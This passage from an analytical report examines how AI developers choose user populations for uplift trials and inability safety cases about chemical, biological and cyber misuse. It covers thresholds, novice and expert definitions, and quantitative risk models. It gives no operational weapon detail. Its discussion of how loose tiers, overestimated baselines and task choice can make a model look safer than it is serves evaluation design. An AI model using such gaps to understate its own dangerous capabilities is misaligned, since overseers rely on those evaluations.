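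The template's definition of uplift differs from the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, because it counts only a move to a higher tier. If the three users in the five-step example stand for neighbouring tiers, the novice counts as uplifted, because they rise from 1 to 15 per cent and pass the intermediate practitioner's unaided 8 per cent. The intermediate practitioner has the largest gain in percentage points, from 8 to 27 per cent, but does not count as uplifted because they remain below the expert's unaided 50 per cent.

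Wide tiers therefore make a safety case easier to pass. A developer could use narrower tiers or also report gains within each tier. Goemans and colleagues themselves call for a more nuanced account of uplift, which would also cover attacks that become larger or more frequent but no more sophisticated.

They advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system can't enable these, they consider it unlikely that other areas are of high concern. This works if the system has to supply the capability itself, but less well if the user supplies part of it, because a system that is useless to the technical non-expert could still help a practitioner who corrects its mistakes. The template can cover this case because its risk models include actors up to states, but a developer who tested only the easiest risk models would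 miss it.

One of the template's test methods, in which a person guides an automated test, suits this problem because the evaluator can vary the guidance to find the least help the system needs to succeed. The evaluator could then ask which users are able to give that help, such as the one-sentence hints in Reilly and colleagues' laboratory test.

### Weak data on people

To use the template, the developer needs scores both for people working unaided and for people using the system. Goemans and colleagues warn that participants' motivation and practical constraints may not resemble those of real attackers. They conclude that a lack of reliable data on human uplift "reduces the credibility of an inability safety case".

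Developers can ask experts to estimate the unaided scores instead, but overestimates could make a system look safer than it is. Suppose experts in the five-step example thought intermediate practitioners succeeded 20 per cent of the time unaided, when the true rate was 8 per cent. The novice with the system, at 15 per cent, would no longer appear to have moved up a tier. Virology experts made this kind of error when they overestimated the beginners in the Active Site trial. Such an overestimate is cautious in a forecast of danger, but in this template it raises the score that users must reach with the system to count as uplift.

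Goemans and colleagues also note that evaluators may face commercial pressure to choose tasks that the system performs poorly on, so they suggest outside review of the tasks and score thresholds. They would like future safety cases to give each claim a probability instead of treating it as true. A developer could then show that a claim about experts, for instance, rested on weaker evidence than one about novices.

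### Testing one group to judge a threshold for another

Amazon's CBRN threshold concerns non-experts, but some of the early evidence came from experts. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) assessed the Nova Premier model with benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies. According to a summary by Gupta and colleagues, three experts scored 120 prompts in the biology test, and the result was below the threshold. An expert can judge whether an answer is accurate, but that judgement doesn't show whether a non-expert would have asked the right question, noticed an error or known what to do next.

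The participants in Amazon's later study, which had 527 teams, were much closer to the user named in Amazon's threshold. Gupta and colleagues still had to turn "non-subject matter expert" into limits on participants' education. In every field except nuclear, those limits excluded people with no training, who are also non-experts.

They also had to decide what "reliably" means. They asked graders how likely each plan was to work, then compared the average with how often known plots by non-state groups and individuals had led to the use of a weapon.

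| Field | Share of past plots that led to use of a weapon | Lower of the two expert groups' average estimates for plans made with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% |
| Biological | 26% | 7% |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% |

By this measure, only the radiological plans were reliable enough to be a concern. But the bar is lowest in the field where past attackers failed most often, and it comes from only three successes in 42 plots. The threshold is about non-experts, but the past attackers used to set the bar were a mixed group whose training may have been very different from that of the study's participants.

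A test can also cover the wrong field. OpenAI has a single threshold for biological and chemical threats and uses biological evaluations as the indicator for both. Amazon's results are a reason for caution about this approach, because graders rated the model's instruction much more highly in the chemical plans than in the biological ones. Gupta and colleagues recommend evaluating each field separately.

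Testing a system alone suits thresholds that assume no human help. OpenAI doesn't have to recruit novices or experts to find out whether Astra can attack hardened systems without a person. But if a system fails the same test, that is much weaker evidence of what the moderately skilled actor Amazon names could do with it, since that person might have corrected the failure.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5, without safeguards, can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. But it judges that the model has not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two chemical and biological thresholds, which concerns novel weapons.

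Both can be true if the model helps a well-resourced group with work that specialists already understand, but doesn't help it enough to develop something new. This would fit the specialists' reports that the earlier Mythos Preview was useful mainly for saving time. A reader who knew only that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 could wrongly conclude that it offers little to trained teams.

### Who counts as a novice

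OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background. This is closer to the template's "technical non-expert" than to its "non-technical novice", who has no technical, coding or security expertise. In the trials, the word covers an even wider range. Some of the novices in the SecureBio and Scale AI study had backgrounds in English or film, half of those in Active Site's trial came from biological fields, and those in the reverse-engineering experiment averaged two years of experience.

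Some SecureBio and Scale AI participants would therefore know too little to meet OpenAI's definition of a novice, while many of the reverse engineers would probably know more than it requires. A developer should compare the entry criteria of a "novice" trial with the threshold before citing the result.

Vague terms also make it hard for outsiders to check a developer's decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria. Every developer scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Such vagueness could matter in court, since a Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear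 what would count as a violation.

Results from one group can sometimes support a claim about another, depending on whether the claim is about success or uplift. If people with more training fail at a task even with a model's help, people with less training will probably fail too. If people with less training succeed, those with more probably can as well. One exception is when an expert rejects correct advice that a beginner would have followed.

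Uplift does not follow that order. In the five-step example, a trial with only novices or only experts would have underestimated the gain for people in between.

OpenAI's High level in biology requires both that the model add meaningful help and that the novice be able to create a threat with it. In Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, no PhD-level biologist wrote a complete protocol, which is reasonable evidence that people with only a basic background would not have written one either. The trial doesn't show how much the model would have improved their attempts.

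## Which user population an inability argument should assume

An inability argument makes a claim about every realistic user of a model, but a trial can test only a few groups of people, so the developer's choice of group can determine the result. The developer could assume a novice, an intermediate practitioner or an expert, test all three, or weight each group by how much harm it might cause.

### The case for novices

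Novices far outnumber people with scientific training. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how many people worldwide could afford to attempt a biological attack alone or in a very small group. About 150,000 of them have a PhD in laboratory biology, 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million have neither.

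A developer's decision to release a model also affects the threat from novices more than the threat from experts who can already cause a given harm. Those experts are a threat whether or not the developer releases the model, while a novice becomes one only if the model makes up for what they lack.

One objection is that few novices would attempt an attack, and fewer would keep trying. Righetti estimates that 0.3 in a million PhDs would try in a given year, compared with 0.01 in a million people without a STEM degree. Among attackers who spend a month trying, about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. A model that helped only the most persistent novices would therefore add little risk.

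But there are so many novices that they would still make most of the attempts. Multiplying Righetti's figures gives about two attempts a year by people without a STEM degree, 0.6 by STEM graduates and 0.045 by PhDs, or about one every 22 years. These figures rest on rough judgements, and most attempts by novices would fail.

### Amazon's reasons for leaving people out

Amazon's trial of CBRN plans set a minimum and a maximum level of education in most fields. Gupta and colleagues explain that people with no relevant training can't turn a model's instructions into action and would meet obstacles at every stage of an attack, even with a very capable model. The nuclear scenario had no minimum because it was about smuggling, which no standard degree covers.

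The trial could have tested this assumption about novices. The SecureBio and Scale AI study included people with backgrounds in English and film, and models helped its novices a lot with written questions. That is a reason to measure what untrained people can do before ruling them out, though it doesn't show that they could carry out a plan.

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for excluding people with more training. First, they can already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would confuse their existing skill with the model's help, "inflating the measured effect". Second, the question in safety frameworks is whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat.

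The claim that including experts inflates uplift is mostly wrong for a trial with a control group, because the comparison subtracts what people can do unaided. Suppose a trial recruits equal numbers of the novices and experts from the five-step example. Without the system, an average of 25.5 per cent succeed, and with it 39 per cent do. The gain is 13.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 14 points for novices alone. As a ratio, uplift falls from 15 for novices alone to about 1.5, so including experts would hide the novices' gain.

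Amazon's claim does hold for measures without a control group. One such measure was the reliability of the plans, which Gupta and colleagues compared with past plots. Experts would have raised that score through their own skill. They could also have distorted the measure of how much the model improved existing plans. An expert might use the four extra hours for revision better than a novice would, and the resulting improvement would be attributed to the model.

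Both problems are simple to fix. Researchers can report results separately for each level of training, and they can give some participants the extra time without the model.

The idea that trained people are already capable is also doubtful. Even PhD-level biologists failed to write a complete protocol with Claude Mythos Preview, and Amazon's limit excluded anyone with as little as a minor in the life sciences.

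Amazon's threshold specifies non-experts, so its point about what the frameworks require is a good reason for Amazon to test them. But that point doesn't show that a threshold should specify only non-experts.

### The case for experts

Experts may benefit from a model's new abilities first, because they can use a partial answer that would leave a novice stuck. If a developer waits until novices show uplift in a trial, experts may already have been using the same capability for months or years.

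Experts can also attempt worse harms. Righetti distinguishes between spreading existing skills to more people and increasing what the most skilled people can do. The estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year mainly covers the spread of skills, so Righetti treats it as a lower bound on the total biological risk. If AI could also help attackers identify more dangerous viruses, the estimate would rise to 50,000.

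Experts are few, but AI could still help many of them. Righetti estimates that only about 20 per cent of laboratory biology PhDs could do the laboratory work today, which weakens the usual reply that experts are already capable. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, but it failed several times to make biological agents and turned to a chemical weapon.

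The evidence on whether experts benefit first is mixed. PhD biologists seemed to gain more than students in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, but novices gained far more than experts in the reverse-engineering experiment. Experts probably benefit first on tasks too hard for them to do alone, and novices on tasks that experts already do well.

Even so, tests with experts are a useful early warning. A developer could run them on each new model and treat a large gain as a reason to start a trial with novices, or to strengthen safeguards before running one. The Active Site trial can't provide this warning because, as one of its organisers writes in the post for METR, it directly addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work that they could not otherwise do.

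Experts vary so much that two randomly chosen groups may not be comparable unless both are large. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and varying which comes first. The method works less well if the expert learns something from the first task that helps with the second.

### The case for intermediate practitioners

Intermediate practitioners combine some of the expert's ability to repair a system's errors with much of the novice's need for its help.

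Righetti's estimates give some support to this view. Righetti compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI helps people both plan an attack and do the laboratory work.

| Group | People who could afford to try | Could do the laboratory work now | Could do it with the future AI | Would try each year, per million, now | Would try each year, per million, with the future AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
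| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Multiplying the figures in each row gives the expected number of people who are both able and willing. PhDs make up just over half of that number today. But of the increase due to AI, STEM graduates account for 73 per cent, people without a STEM degree for 22 per cent and PhDs for 5 per cent. STEM graduates would still account for about 69 per cent if AI didn't make anyone more willing to try.

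PhDs gain the most in percentage points, so a developer who looked only at uplift would pick them. STEM graduates contribute more to the total increase because there are so many of them, and people without a STEM degree contribute less because so few would succeed even with AI. These success rates are assumptions about a future system and have not been measured in a trial.

Many of the 20 million STEM graduates studied engineering or computing, so they would be novices in a biology laboratory, not intermediate practitioners. Righetti adds that the categories become less distinct for anyone who spends more than two years on the task, since a graduate could complete a PhD instead.

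A developer could define the user population more precisely by choosing participants by skill rather than by degree. It could test volunteers, without AI, on each step of a harmless task and recruit those who complete some steps but not all. The results would then apply to a known level of skill.

It is less certain that people in the middle gain the most. The five-step example gives that result partly because of the numbers chosen for it. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more from chatbots than technical participants did, although the difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who assumed an intermediate practitioner based on that example alone could miss a larger gain among novices.

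### Testing every plausible group

A developer could instead test novices, intermediate practitioners and experts, and base the inability argument on the results for whichever group the model enables most. The developer would then not have to guess in advance which group that is.

A developer who makes an inability argument claims that a model can't help anyone cause a given harm, so one plausible group that it does help is enough to refute the argument. The developer may reply that hardly anyone in that group would want to cause harm. That could be a good reason to release the model, but it is an argument about how likely misuse is rather than what the model can do, so the developer should present it that way and provide evidence about intent.

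The main practical objection is cost. According to the METR post, most of a trial's cost is fixed, and adding another AI model is easy once researchers have recruited participants. Adding another group of people is harder because researchers must recruit again, and experts are the hardest to recruit. The post identifies a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run such a trial, as a bigger obstacle than money.

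A developer also has to define "enables most" before it sees the results. In the five-step example, a developer could choose the novice by citing the ratio, the intermediate practitioner by citing percentage points, or the expert by citing the final success rate.

Chance is a further problem, because the highest of several uncertain results is usually too high. If the true gain is 10 percentage points in all three groups, and chance typically shifts each measured result by about 6 points, the highest of the three will average about 15 points. If the model helps none of the groups, there is still about a 14 per cent chance that at least one of three independent tests will show a significant effect at the 5 per cent level.

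Gupta and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their trial by requiring stronger evidence when they made more comparisons. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect, which is the more dangerous mistake in an inability argument. A developer could instead claim inability only if the top of each group's confidence interval would be acceptable. Small trials produce wide intervals, so they would make this claim harder to support.

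### Weighting each group by expected harm

Letting the most enabled group decide ignores how many people are in it and what they might do. A developer who wants to include both can estimate the harm that the model adds through each group:

added harm = attempts per year × uplift × severity

Uplift here is the increase in the chance of success. Severity is the average harm from a successful attempt, scaled so that the average for novices is 1. In the following example, the uplift figures come from the five-step model, and the numbers of attempts and the severities are invented.

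| Group | Attempts per year | Uplift | Severity | Added harm | Added harm if novice uplift is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20 | 0.14 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Intermediate practitioners | 4 | 0.19 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Experts | 0.5 | 0.13 | 30 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Novices come first, but only just. If a trial then showed that their uplift was 0.01 instead of 0.14, intermediate practitioners would come first.

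A developer who tested only novices would see the added harm fall by 93 per cent, from 2.8 to 0.2. But the total across all three groups would fall by only about 37 per cent, from 7.0 to 4.4.

Experts cause most of the harm in this example even before the release. Half of their attempts succeed without the system, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 7.5 units of harm a year, compared with 0.2 for novices and about 1.0 for intermediate practitioners. The release increases the harm from experts, but it increases the harm from novices by more. A government that wants to reduce all attacks might concentrate on experts, while a developer deciding whether to release a model should consider how much harm the release would add.

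The ranking is very sensitive to the inputs. If the experts' severity were 45 instead of 30, their added harm would be 2.9 and they would rank first. Nobody knows such numbers that precisely. For example, Righetti's 90 per cent range for deaths in an epidemic caused by an attack is 100,000 to 10 million.

Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit on risk in their 2024 safety case template because, they argued, nobody could reliably evaluate a model against one, and numbers would suggest more rigour than the evidence supports. A developer can reply that any choice of user already involves a judgement about how many such users there are, what they intend and how severe the harm could be. Writing that judgement down lets other people challenge it.

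### What published risk models found

Published models multiply similar quantities but use ranges instead of single numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one such method. Researchers first estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. They then ask experts how each part of the estimate would change if an AI system reached a given score on a benchmark. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to show how uncertain the total is.

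Righetti's model multiplies the number of people, their chance of succeeding in the laboratory, their chance of carrying out the rest of the plan, the share who would try, the chance that a release causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. The model's estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent with the future AI. The 90 per cent range for the second figure is 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

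This model assumes that every group would cause equally severe harm, so it leaves out one of the main arguments for focusing on experts, which is that they could cause more severe harm. The table of Righetti's estimates implies that a PhD's success would have to cause 14 times as much harm as a STEM graduate's for the two groups to add equal risk. The tenfold difference in harm between experts and intermediate practitioners in the invented example would not be enough.

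*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It calculates the risk of each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. With the best AI systems of 2025, the modelled risk rises in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase is largest for amateur phishing, but overall the paper finds no consistent tendency for AI to help less skilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

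That result doesn't isolate the effect of skill, because the targets and methods also differ between scenarios. An amateur sending phishing emails and a state running a spying operation need different things from an AI system. Murray and colleagues also chose only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

Most of the estimates came from an AI model simulating several cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and their estimates showed a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones. In the two scenarios where risk fell, the reason given in the simulated estimates was that AI would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from how the AI model estimated uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

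The simple formula is incomplete because it assumes that AI changes only the chance of success. Murray and colleagues let AI change all four quantities, and no single one was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. Suppose AI also encouraged more novices to try, so that their attempts in the invented example rose from 20 to 30. The harm from novices would then rise from 0.2 to 4.5, an increase of 4.3 instead of 2.8.

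### Experts as an upper bound for novices

Testing experts could save a developer from having to test anyone else, because people who know less will probably fail wherever experts fail.

The reasoning doesn't extend to uplift, which can be larger among people with less training. It can fail even for success if experts reject correct answers. The more capable agent in the earlier example gets each of the five steps right 95 per cent of the time. A novice who leaves its correct work alone succeeds 79 per cent of the time, while an expert who wrongly overrides one correct step in ten succeeds only 56 per cent of the time, despite repairing far more errors. This will become a more serious weakness in tests with experts as AI systems improve, because experts will have more correct work to override. Researchers can check for it by also testing the system alone.

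Experts in a test may also have less time or less practice with AI than determined novices. The experts in the SecureBio and Scale AI study, for example, had no AI and much less time than the novices. Expert results give a convincing upper bound only if the experts have the same tools as the novices, at least as much time, and some training in using the system.

Finally, the amount of harm depends on how many people try as well as how often they succeed. If 20 experts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 17 per cent, and even a far lower rate would lead to many successes if enough novices tried. So the developer needs a test large enough to rule out even low success rates, or much easier tasks that would reveal partial ability.

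### Mixed teams

Assuming a single user leaves out teams whose members know different things. A programmer can catch errors in a computer program that a biologist would miss, and the biologist can do the same for a biological result.

Suppose the first three steps of the five-step task belong to one field and the last two to another. A user who is an expert in the first field and a novice in the second succeeds with the system 18 per cent of the time. A user with the opposite expertise succeeds 52 per cent of the time. If the two work together and each checks the steps in their own field, they succeed 63 per cent of the time, as often as one person who is an expert in both.

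The team's uplift could still be small, because two experts may also do well together without the system. To measure the uplift, researchers need to compare teams that have the system with teams that don't. If they compare a team using the system with one person working alone, they will count the second person's help as the system's.

Teams also have to coordinate their work, and each additional member might reveal the plan or lose interest. A trial may not capture these disadvantages. Righetti's estimates only cover groups of up to five people. A developer whose threshold mentions a small organisation, as some of OpenAI's cyber thresholds do, can't rely on results from individuals.

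### When agents supply the skill

If an agent can do the whole task without help, the choice of user hardly matters to an inability argument, because the argument fails for anyone who can start the agent and give it a goal. For example, after RAND repeated its cyber trial with an agent, a developer could not have defended an inability argument about those challenges by assuming a less skilled user.

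An agent may make a user's expertise nearly irrelevant to one part of an attack while another part still depends on it. A person may still have to do physical work, recognise a silent error or avoid detection. The developer should choose users according to the tasks left to a person, which may require different skills from those the threshold describes. For example, a programmer may be an expert at directing an agent but a novice at the laboratory work it plans.

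Agents also change which group adds the most expected harm. With the more capable agent, uplift in the five-step example is 0.78 for novices, 0.76 for intermediate practitioners and 0.43 for experts. If attempts and severities stay the same, the added harm is 15.6, 9.1 and 6.5 respectively. The novices' share of the total rises from 40 to 50 per cent, because all three groups now succeed often and novices make most of the attempts.

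But severity may not stay the same. The example assumes that novices cause less harm per success because they attempt simpler attacks. If an agent let them attempt what intermediate practitioners attempt now, the severity of their attacks would rise from 1 to 3 and their added harm from 15.6 to 46.8. Murray and colleagues looked for a similar effect by asking whether AI would let attackers move on to larger targets. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware and mixed results for attacks on infrastructure, but their estimates for current AI were based on systems from 2025.

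Goemans and colleagues point out that a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker would be using the model directly, so they call for evaluating this case separately. If the attacker shares the agent, novices can use it too. A trial that gives novices only a standard chatbot would then underestimate what they could do, even if the participants were perfectly representative.
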